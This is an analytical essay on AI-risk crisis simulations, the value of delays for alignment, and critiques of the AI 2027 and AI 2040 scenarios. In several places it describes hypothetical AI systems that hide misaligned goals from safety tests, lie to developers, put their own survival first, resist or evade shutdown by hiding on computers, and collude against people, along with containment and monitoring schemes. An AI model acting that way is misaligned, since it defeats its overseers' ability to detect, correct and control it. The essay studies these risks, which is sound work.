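In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise run by the AI Futures Project. A dozen people took part. Two played the American President and his chief of staff, and one represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round simulated a few months, during which the AI grew more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

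Adler rolled dice to find out what the AI valued, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Other players may never learn this. In another of the project's games, American companies' safety tests missed that the AI wanted power, because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway.

Adler admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Any game with a superintelligent character has this problem, since no player can think of a plan beyond human ability. Either the AI plays below its supposed strength, or the facilitator has to rule that a vague plan succeeds.

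RAND runs shorter games with a fixed story. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour game, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the President on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Adviser.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. They ask questions, discuss what the attack means for American security, consider options prepared by their imaginary staff, and recommend one to the President. Players who blamed China wanted very different responses than those who blamed terrorists or a rogue AI, and the government could not have carried out all of these responses together.

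In the second turn, about a week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computers. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible at that point. Nobody plays the AI, because the designers decided its actions in advance.

Intelligence Rising is played in one room, typically by four rival teams that represent governments such as the United States and China as well as AI developers. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had chosen to block all chip exports to China. The moderator, rather than the players, introduced the idea that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

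### What the players did

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In these games, a race "generally emerges" between technology firms, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally, according to a summary in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

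These findings support the claim that competition leads companies to cut safety, and they suggest that threats may turn into attacks without ending the race. They predate *AI 2027*, so its plot can't have influenced the players. But the findings are given as "generally" and "often" rather than as counts, and a facilitator who remembers the dramatic games best could easily overstate how common a race was.

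RAND's Two Moonshots scenario comes closer to the decision facing the committee in *AI 2027*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report from the same series, describes six runs of it. American intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion on an attempt to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has passed what it regards as the threshold for AGI and asks the government for help.

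Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

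Players in these games disagreed even though they all received the same reports about China. Fear of a rival seems to have mattered most to players who were not very afraid of the AI. OpenBrain's committee could split in the same way even if its members agreed about the evidence.

Government involvement can also fail to restore caution for reasons unrelated to a foreign rival. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members after criminals had used a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government in the story had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a national asset. The players also had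 no independent way to check the developer's account of the risks. The danger in the exercise was misuse, but a government with a stake in a misaligned model would face the same conflict of interest.

Accounts of the AI Futures Project's games include two with opposite results, both involving the same player. In the first, the American government was competent and very worried about AI. It led an international pause, and people easily kept control. In the second, China had the competent and worried government, while the American government and companies behaved as the players expected them to in reality. The AIs won easily. China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and unconcerned, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

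*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a third game, in which the AI rebelled openly and the players shut down AI around the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players counted the game as a loss because they largely agreed that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone.

Three games are almost no evidence of how often players lose control, especially since people are more likely to write about memorable games. RAND has run far more, completing 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year by October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, who says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's reports therefore concentrate on what players wished they had. For instance, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 players about a biological threat created with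 AI. Its proposals include better disease surveillance and early warning. Such proposals are useful to a government preparing for a crisis, but they don't show how often a narrow lead makes people cut back on safety.

### What the rules decide in advance

A game can test a causal link only if the players' choices can stop the cause from producing the effect. In these games, the designers fixed some of the most important links before play began.

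| Game | Games reported | What the design settles | What players decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Rival states and companies develop AI | How much to prioritise safety, and whether to use force |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027* | The default pace of AI progress and the odds of misalignment | Deals, pauses, attacks and the AI's plans |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China attempts to build AGI within a year | Whether America speeds up or seeks an understanding |
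| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents are already out of control | How America responds |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | AI has helped create a biological threat | How the government responds |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals exploit a state-backed model | Whether to act against its developer |

Two Moonshots can't show whether China would race, and Robot Insurgency can't show whether AI would escape. Intelligence Rising leaves more to the players, but players on rival teams may compete just because they think they're supposed to.

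Dice similarly affect how often AI takes over. If the dice make the AI misaligned in half of all games, and a misaligned AI wins 60% of the time, players will lose control in 30% of games. If the designer raises the chance of misalignment to 80%, players will lose control in 48% of games, even though they play no worse. The share of misaligned AIs that win is more informative, but it still depends on how generously the facilitator judges the AI's plans.

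A facilitator's rulings can affect almost every part of a game. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer, describes a test of The Endgame in which about 40 people played three rounds. The rules did not limit a team's money, chips or staff, so teams could declare almost any action and wait for the facilitator to rule on it. The United States and China went to war early. A previous version had included the European Union, but its players found little to do. The designer suspects that having only two states "perhaps presupposes conflict between them". Someone who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures game, which took more than six hours, wished that both relied less on the facilitator's quick judgements.

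The AI Futures Project's games have a further weakness as evidence for its scenario, *AI 2027*. Earlier games informed the scenario, and later ones take the speed of AI progress from it. If a later game ends in a takeover like the scenario's, that is partly because the players started with the scenario's assumptions.

The players are rarely typical leaders either. Those in the Washington game were well-known AI thinkers and prominent current or former officials. Many had probably thought about rogue AI for years, so they may pause more readily than a real committee would. The European exercises are better in this respect because their players were senior officials. Even so, players can pause a project without losing investors or start a war without killing anyone, so a game could exaggerate caution as well as aggression.

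### Language models as players

Researchers can also have language models play the governments, which makes it easy to repeat a game hundreds of times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play eight fictional countries over 14 turns. All five escalated to some degree. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

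*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but often differed on particular actions. When the models simulated a discussion among several players, it was implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, though such traits would presumably affect a real government's policy.

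The models in both studies are out of date, and newer ones may be much better at playing a role. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report by NSI, describes a NATO exercise about the Arctic in which an AI played Russia. NATO defence attachés who took part, and experts on Russia who did not, then judged how plausible its behaviour was. A good score would mean that the AI behaved as experts expect Russia to behave, but the experts could be wrong.

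The same problem makes language models weak evidence about a race to superintelligence. A model learns from what people have written, including much commentary and fiction in which the United States and China race. If it races in a game, it may only be repeating a common story. Running the model 1,000 times doesn't help, because every run shares any errors the model has learned about governments. A model playing a president also doesn't have to answer to voters.

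The results may be better evidence about the advice that leaders will get from AI. In the game where China was the cautious power, players found that once AI became capable enough, everyone with influence needed AI advisers. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a related use of such games at the CIA, in which participants try out AI assistants for intelligence work. If advisers built on language models tend to recommend escalation, that would matter even if the models simulate presidents poorly.

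### Finding what the designers missed

The best defence of these games is that they reveal possibilities nobody had considered. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped design Cold War crisis games, pointed out that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. Other players can suggest some of those things. Smith and colleagues similarly recommend games for problems where researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they affect one another.

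In the game with the cautious Chinese government, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important because new chips would make up a larger share of the remaining supply. In a hypothetical case where the world's stock of AI chips equals 30 months of production, one month's output adds about 3% to the stock. If an attack destroys 80% of the chips, the same output adds about 17%. A government that bombs data centres to slow a race could therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

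In the Washington game, the players switched off every AI, including any that might have helped them find or defeat the rogue one. Anyone planning a global shutdown should consider this drawback, though it doesn't prove that a shutdown is a mistake, since the other AIs might have been misaligned too.

Neither idea depends on who played the game or how often it ended that way. Once a game has suggested a possibility, people can check the reasoning separately. A claim such as "companies generally race" does depend on those things, because the evidence for it is how the players behaved.

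### Testing one link

A controlled experiment could show whether a narrow lead makes players cut back on safety. The AI Futures Project's two contrasting games come close to one, but a single game of each kind can't separate the effect of the cautious government from luck or differences in the players.

Researchers could randomly assign people to committees of five, each running an AI company. Every committee would get the same budget, the same description of its model and the same worrying but inconclusive memo from its safety team. The nearest rival would be one month behind for half the committees and six months behind for the rest. Each committee would decide whether to stop using the model, and for how long, before a facilitator makes any rulings. The researchers would choose the main measure in advance, and whoever records the decisions would not know each committee's lead.

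Suppose 70% of committees with a short lead would keep using the model, compared with 40% of those with a long lead. The researchers would need about 84 games for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about four times as many if the difference were half as large. Running 84 games at the pace of RAND's first 52 runs would take more than a year and a half, though a game with a single decision should take much less time than a full exercise.

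A third group with no rival would show how often people continue only because the model is useful. The researchers could also vary the strength of the safety team's evidence to see whether better evidence changes more decisions than a longer lead does.

To test whether players behave like real leaders, the researchers could give some committees a disguised version of a decision a company has already made. One candidate is OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some of its training while Anthropic declined to. If most committees chose not to pause, the game would probably exaggerate the pressure to race.

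## How much safety extra time would buy

An experiment with committees could show that a short lead makes people keep using a model they have doubts about, but not that switching it off would have prevented a takeover. Whether it would have depends on how hard alignment is and on what researchers would do with the extra time.

### Three levels of difficulty

The table gives invented chances of an AI takeover for two hypothetical developers. The hurried one can spend two months on alignment before building superintelligence, and the patient one can spend two years.

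| How hard alignment is | Hurried developer | Patient developer | Risk added by hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3% | 1% | 2 points |
| Middling | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Out of reach | 98% | 96% | 2 points |

Racing adds a lot of risk only in the middle row.

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, so people have to assign each one a probability. How dangerous they think AI is overall is a poor guide to how much they should value extra time. An optimist who gives the easy row 80% and the others 10% each puts the risk at 19% with hurry and 12% with patience. A pessimist who gives the bottom row 80% and the others 10% each puts it at 86% and 79%. Both think patience removes about 7 percentage points of risk, while someone who gives the middle row 80% expects it to remove about 40.

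The rows also depend on the length of the delay. If a problem takes five years to solve, a developer with two years can't solve it, but a world that waits ten could. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, helps mainly if researchers are already close to a fix.

### Where writers place the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares think the time a company could gain by pausing would be too short to solve alignment with present methods. Researchers can test a method only on AI that is too weak to take over, but the method has to work on AI that could. If it fails at that point, nobody gets a second attempt. A halt of several decades might help, because people could look for different methods or even find ways to enhance human intelligence first.

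Others expect to fix misalignment as it appears. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers who can't solve alignment can still catch and correct misaligned models, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. On this view, a developer mainly needs enough time to retrain and retest a misaligned model.

A racing developer may not have even that much time. Suppose each training attempt takes six weeks and has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, and the tests catch 90% of misaligned ones. A developer with two months gets one attempt. It has a 50% chance of getting an aligned model, a 5% chance of getting a misaligned model that passes the tests, and a 45% chance of getting a model it knows is misaligned with no time to replace it. With a year, it can make up to eight attempts. The chance of ending up with an aligned model rises to about 91%, and the developer almost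 never runs out of time. But the chance of trusting a misaligned model also rises, to about 9%, because each new attempt could produce a misaligned model that passes the tests. More time lets the developer replace the models that fail the tests, but it needs better tests to catch the misaligned ones that pass.

*Putting up Bumpers* is one company's version of a common approach. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* critiques Google's published safety plan and lists the plan's assumptions. Google assumes there will be enough time to work out protections once dangerous capabilities emerge, which requires somebody to recognise the dangerous level and tests that can detect it. Google also expects to use AI to help align later AI, so it has to devote enough computing power to that work. An intelligence explosion would most directly make the assumption about time harder to meet. At the pace of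 *AI 2027*, AI would advance as much during a three-month fix as it ordinarily would in about six years.

Kokotajlo's position is between these two. He told 80,000 Hours that people could probably solve alignment with enough time, but not in a few months. One reason is that a capable misaligned model might hide its goals until it no longer had to, so developers can't rely on trial and error. There may also be several new kinds of AI on the way to superintelligence, and developers may have to stop or start again with each, so the delays add up. And making AI safe may unavoidably take longer, just as making a car safe means paying for seat belts.

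The possibility that a model could hide its goals is the strongest argument against fixing problems as they appear, but it is also a reason to doubt that waiting helps. A model that can hide its goals for two months may be able to hide them for two years. Kokotajlo's argument depends on researchers inventing better ways to detect hidden goals, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### Six months in *AI 2027*

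In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few months are enough to align a superintelligence. After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and returns to an older model. It then trains a new series, Safer-1 to Safer-4, whose reasoning is in English so that people can check it. Meanwhile, a merger with other American projects keeps OpenBrain ahead of China. By April 2028, about six months after the vote, Safer-4 is superintelligent and does what its makers intended. China's AI is still misaligned, so Safer-4 makes a deal with it.

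Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares this ending to a "hail mary pass", a long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game. He thinks it shows that success is possible in theory but isn't much of a strategy. The criticism seems right, because OpenBrain has to find a readable kind of AI that is nearly as capable as Agent-4 before DeepCent catches up. If the search had taken two years, the same cautious vote would have given the lead to a rival whose AI was misaligned. The committee has no way of knowing in October whether the search will succeed in time.

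### The *AI 2040* estimates

In a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, Lifland made numerical estimates for the plans in *AI 2040*. The table follows Hamamoto's account of the supplement. The middle columns show Lifland's median estimates, assuming the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. Takeoff means the time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. The last column shows the range of answers from five of the scenario's authors.

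| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| C: leader spends part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation slows companies | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |

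If a race carries a 75% risk of takeover, the chance of both a race and a takeover is about 19% if a race is 25% likely, and about 38% if it is 50% likely. Following Plan A in every future that would otherwise have a race would lower the overall chance of a takeover by about 12 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second.

The upper figures combine Larsen's view of how likely a race is with Lifland's view of how it would end, so it is cleaner to multiply each person's own numbers. Lifland thinks a race is 25% likely, which gives a 19% chance of a race that ends in takeover. Kokotajlo thinks a race is 30% likely and, under somewhat looser assumptions, has only a 10% chance of avoiding takeover, which gives 27%. Greenblatt thinks a race is 28% likely and has a 55% chance of avoiding takeover, which gives about 13%. These products leave out takeovers under other plans.

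All of these numbers are guesses, including any calculated by multiplying two others. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise values, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

The authors disagree more about how often a race would avoid AI takeover by luck than about how well a verified slowdown would do. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, the slowdown, but from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under the race. The slowdown therefore adds at least 60 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimates and at most 26 by Greenblatt's.

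Extra time also can't explain all the differences in the table. Plan C's takeoff is only a few weeks longer than Plan D's, yet Lifland's estimated chance of success is 15 points higher. Going from Plan B to Plan A adds at least three years and raises the estimate by 22 points. Perhaps a few weeks help a great deal when the leader takes them at the most dangerous moment, but it seems at least as likely that a leader willing to stop would also be more careful in other ways.

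The race and Plan A differ far more in research effort than in time. Hamamoto reports that the supplement gives the race 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A one million. If the race's researchers continued at the same rate for six years, they would complete 1,200 researcher-years, about 0.1% of Plan A's total. The computing power for safety differs even more, by a factor of 200,000. Lifland's 72% therefore depends on a huge research programme as well as the delay.

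### What Plan A would do with the time

Plan A's basic aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", as Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026), instead of a single year. The extra time is partly meant to help governments, which would otherwise have to deal with mass job loss and a huge concentration of power within a few months. Most of the detailed planning, though, is about alignment.

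In the scenario, the United States and China pause new training runs in 2029 while they declare their chips and inspect each other's data centres. Research restarts in 2030, and each country can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. In 2035, when AI matches or surpasses top human experts in every field, the countries stop making it more capable.

They don't assume that these expert-level systems are aligned. Astral Codex Ten explains that safety at this stage depends on keeping the AI contained even if it tries to escape. The connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the AI does and alert people to anything suspicious. Experts constantly attack the defences to find weaknesses. With less pressure to race, developers can also keep the models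 reasoning in language that people can read.

The contained systems then work on alignment. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described a progression from AI that people can merely control to AI that is honest in most situations, then to designs that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe. He doubts that a decade of purely human research would be enough, but he thinks a billion aligned AI researchers working at 100 times human speed could plausibly finish in a few years.

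Plan A depends on the AI becoming honest, which is the step that goes wrong in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 in that scenario is also an excellent alignment researcher that people are watching. But Plan A has far more people watching, gives them years to do it, and lets them extend the pause indefinitely if they aren't satisfied. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%.

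A longer pause would give researchers more time, but Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, lists reasons not to wait for fifty years. One is that agreements decay. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project could also make progress on hidden chips, and better technology might eventually let people train dangerous AI on university computers. Lifland puts the chance that the deal collapses or loses much of its force within five years at 35–40%. Forethought's critique adds that later presidents may not share the fear of takeover that made the deal possible, and that public support may fade.

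### Delay without better research

Mowshowitz reports an objection that Plan A turns too few losses into wins. He accepts that the plan needs alignment to be hard enough that a race would fail, yet easy enough to solve before the agreement breaks down. This is the middle row of the table with a time limit added. The objection is strongest for people who think the middle row covers a narrow range of difficulty.

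Extra years buy less safety if they don't improve the research. This could happen under a complete halt to AI development, which the *AI 2040* team calls Plan S. Hamamoto reports that the team is sympathetic to this plan and thinks it might be better than Plan A. But alignment researchers would have only existing models to study and to help them. If the halt broke down after several years, the race would resume with less safety research completed than under Plan A. Supporters of a halt can answer that Plan A is also risky because it builds expert-level AI before anyone knows how to align it. They can add that even a billion copies of such AI may not help much with the hardest parts of alignment, if those require a new idea that the AI can't produce.

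So the choice between the plans depends on how long a deal would last and on what is holding alignment research back. Neither side has much evidence on the second question, which may become clearer only when AI systems have done more alignment research that people can check.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested rules that the United States could adopt before any deal with China. According to Hamamoto, one option would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research that outsiders can see. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The first rule would increase safety research even if it caused no delay. The second would slow the intelligence explosion, but a company could follow it and still spend the nine months improving its products.

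## Objections to detailed scenarios

A common objection to *AI 2027* and its successors is that a story with so many parts is very unlikely to come true, even if each part is plausible. Other critics attack particular assumptions, such as the speed of AI progress or the weakness of humanity's defences. If correct, a few of these objections would break the connection between racing and misalignment, but the best-known technical critique would only change the dates.

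### Why detail misleads

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either event alone. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) points out that the rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, so it applies even when the events in a scenario are connected.

People break the rule easily. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Another group was asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and the median answer was 4.7. Every word of the first kind is also a word of the second kind, so the second number should be at least as high. People gave a higher number for "ing" words because those words are easier to think of.

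In their best-known test, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. People ranked statements about her present life by how likely they were. On average, they ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman made 12 comparisons of this kind, using Linda and a man called Bill, and in all 12 the average ranking put the combination above its less likely part. The participants included doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability.

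Another of their experiments is closer to an AI scenario. Professional forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations together gave a higher probability than a separate group asked about the break alone. The invasion gives a reason for the break, so the longer story is easier to believe. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies this research to futurists, warns that added details can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable.

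The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* makes the race more convincing because it explains how China gets close to the leader. But this detail also makes the scenario less likely, because China could get close without stealing that model in February 2027.

### Six links at 80%

Suppose a reader thinks each of the six causal links between racing and an AI takeover has an 80% chance of holding. If the links are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.8^6, or about 26%. The reader should therefore expect at least one link to fail, even though each is likely to hold.

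The links probably aren't independent, because a government's terror of its rival is likely to make several of them hold at once. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the world is fearful, in which case each link has a 95% chance of holding, and a one-third chance that it is calm, in which case each has a 50% chance. Each link still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold rises to about 50%. It would reach 80% if the links always held or failed together.

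Dependence between steps can also make the whole scenario less likely, because a condition that makes one step more likely may make another less likely. For example, fear of a rival may lead officials to override a warning, but it may also lead them to make threats that stop the race.

None of this applies if each 80% already assumes that the earlier links have held. Multiplying such numbers gives the right answer, 26%, however closely connected the links are. So readers need to know whether the estimates make this assumption before calling the multiplication a mistake.

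### When the replies succeed

Forecasters who split an event into stages often forget to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have already happened. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was doubtful, because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked and should have a better than even chance at the fifth.

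The same mistake could make an AI takeover look too unlikely. Someone might consider six steps separately and give each a 50% chance, for a total of 1.6%. But if the first step has a 50% chance and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 16%, ten times as high. Adding steps can also lower the result artificially. If a cautious forecaster gives 90% to each of ten steps that are almost certain, the total is only 35%.

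This reply works against a critic who has judged each stage separately, but not against estimates that already take the earlier stages into account. Delaney's sabotage estimates, for example, give the likelihood that China would attack if it already expected to lose nearly all its power.

Defenders of scenarios can also say that one story stands for a family of similar ones. If one story has a 0.1% chance, and 200 equally likely variants would lead to the same disaster, the family has a 20% chance. This defense works well for details that could be replaced by others, such as Agent-4's specific goals, but not for claims that every variant depends on. For example, China could catch up in many ways, but none of them leads to an AI takeover if the AI is aligned.

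Another defence is that writing out the details exposes gaps. The AI Futures Project calls this practice "scenario scrutiny" and recommends it for AI policy in a 2025 post. For example, readers of the slowdown ending of the group's *AI 2027* could ask why Agent-4 accepts its shutdown, a question that a general warning about "loss of control" would not have raised. The three-company scenario then explored what might happen if Agent-4 resisted.

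Fixing a gap in a scenario makes it more useful, but not more probable. A reader who no longer sees any gaps may still find the scenario more believable, just as people in the Linda experiment judged "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller" because the added detail fit her description.

### The curve that always reaches infinity

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined one of the supplements to *AI 2027*, the forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder. The critic, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, went through both the explanation and the code.

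The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take a person. In April 2025, that length was about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. In one version of the forecast, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on). Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity in under four years.

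This happens wherever the curve starts, so the current ability of AI, which the forecast is supposed to extrapolate from, hardly affects the result. If a superhuman coder is 16 doublings away, it arrives in about 37 months. If today's AI could manage only tasks one-sixteenth as long, the target would be 20 doublings away but would arrive less than three months later. With a constant doubling time, the four extra doublings would add 18 months.

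The forecasters gave this curve about a 40% probability and didn't vary the 10% figure to reflect their uncertainty. titotal found little justification for either choice, and showed how weak the data were by fitting two curves about equally well to METR's 11 data points. One curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted tasks a few months long. A graph that the team had published as a rough illustration did not come from the model.

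Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, accepted some of its points and promised changes. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a response to titotal, accepts many of the flaws but argues that such models can still be useful in practice. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* also values the critique, but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This point seems fair for a model meant to capture a change in the trend, but it doesn't answer the objection that the curve barely responds to its starting point.

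The critique is convincing, but it concerns only the dates. It doesn't address why a company would keep using an AI it distrusted, and the plot of *AI 2027* doesn't depend on the timelines forecast.

### Whether AI research leads straight to superintelligence

Objections to the speed of takeoff weaken the scenario more, because it depends on a period in which a developer that paused for two months would lose years of progress. If AI improved steadily over a decade, OpenBrain could pause for two months and lose only two months of ordinary progress. It would also have more time to retrain a model that failed its tests.

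The consultant who criticised drafts of *AI 2040* asks readers to imagine showing today's benchmark scores to people 10 or 20 years ago. Those people would probably have expected a transformed world, perhaps one where AI already held great political power or had eliminated much of office work. The consultant thinks that anyone who predicts a sudden jump in AI's power should explain why the gap between test scores and effects won't continue, and suggests three possible causes:

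- AI may rely on memorisation more than people do, so it performs best on tasks that resemble its training.
- A few steps that AI can't do may hold up everything else.
- Many capable AI systems may fail to build on one another's work, as the consultant believes clever psychologists have often failed to do.

A reader replied that the answer depends on which scores people had seen. Exam scores might have misled them, but if they had heard that AI could complete three-hour programming tasks 80% of the time, they might have come close to predicting the roughly $100 billion that AI companies now earn from coding. On this view, the gap comes largely from poor tests. This explanation is plausible for programming, but it leaves open whether AI that excels at programming and research will soon excel at everything else.

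*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI might automate AI research and then stall because data for other fields are slow to collect. Faster AI research wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides can expect it. But Agent-4 wouldn't need to excel at everything to take over if being superhuman at research and hacking already let it control its developer and its successor's training. Slow data collection in other fields would more clearly delay the later steps, in which AI runs factories and armies.

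### Slow adoption and stronger defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even very capable AI to spread slowly, because people have to build useful products and organisations then have to change how they work. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, and treats rapid transformation as a separate claim from rapid self-improvement or the arrival of superintelligence.

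Slow adoption of AI would undermine only parts of *AI 2027*. It would not prevent the committee's decision, because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 inside the company and doesn't need hospitals or banks to change anything. But Agent-5 would find it much harder to gain control of the economy and the armed forces within two years. Slow adoption would also weaken the case for racing, because a few months' lead is worth less if the technology takes decades to put to use, though governments might not realise this.

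In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets aside the scenario's dates and questions its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. In the scenario, AI kills most people with biological weapons, but a world with technology that advanced might also have excellent air filters, quick tests for new pathogens and much better computer security.

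The main difficulty is that AI would design these defences. If all the most capable AI systems worked together against people, as they do in *AI 2027*, they could supply poor defences or none. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest if there are several independent AI developers and at least one has a trustworthy AI. It is also stronger if progress is slow. According to *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, Kokotajlo agrees that a longer timeline could allow more defensive technology.

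If Buterin is right, a company could rush, deploy a misaligned AI and still not cause a catastrophe. His objection doesn't make racing or misalignment less likely, though, and a race could still leave too little time to build the defences. The defences would also need to protect people from more than physical harm, because the takeover in *AI 2027* doesn't depend on killing people.

### An absurd premise

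In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) raises a broader objection to *AI 2040*. He suggests that one plainly absurd premise is enough to dismiss a whole scenario, just as a jury may disregard everything a witness says if the witness lied about one important fact. He finds the economic argument of *AI 2040* weak even if one accepts its claims about technology. Semafor likewise compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed.

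The legal rule makes sense because a lie is evidence that the witness is dishonest, which casts doubt on the rest of the testimony. A mistaken premise in a scenario undermines only the parts that depend on it. If the United States and China would never agree to Plan A, the plan fails as a proposal, but the account of what happens without it can still be right. The plan's authors consider it unlikely, and a race becomes more likely as cooperation becomes less realistic.

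A more important objection may be that AI could bring much less economic growth than *AI 2040* assumes. Governments would then have less reason to fear falling behind, and robots would take longer to replace people. But a state could still race because it feared AI-designed weapons or cyberattacks, neither of which requires an economic boom.

### How the predictions have fared

*AI 2027* never presented 2027 as a confident prediction. When it came out, Alexander suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly about four times in five. *AI 2027*'s own follow-up checks have compared the actual pace of AI progress with the pace in the story.

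| Date | Progress compared with *AI 2027* | What the authors expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| February 2026 | About 65% as fast | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Still about 65% | The same milestone in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | 70–90% as fast | Slightly earlier dates |
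| November 2026 | Speed-up from AI is five months ahead | AI that surpasses human AI researchers, probably in 2027 |

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found the predictions for mid-2025 about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest to verify. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded the predictions for the rest of that year and judged most of the descriptive ones to be on pace. The 65% figure covers quantities such as benchmark scores and computing power, and depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category.

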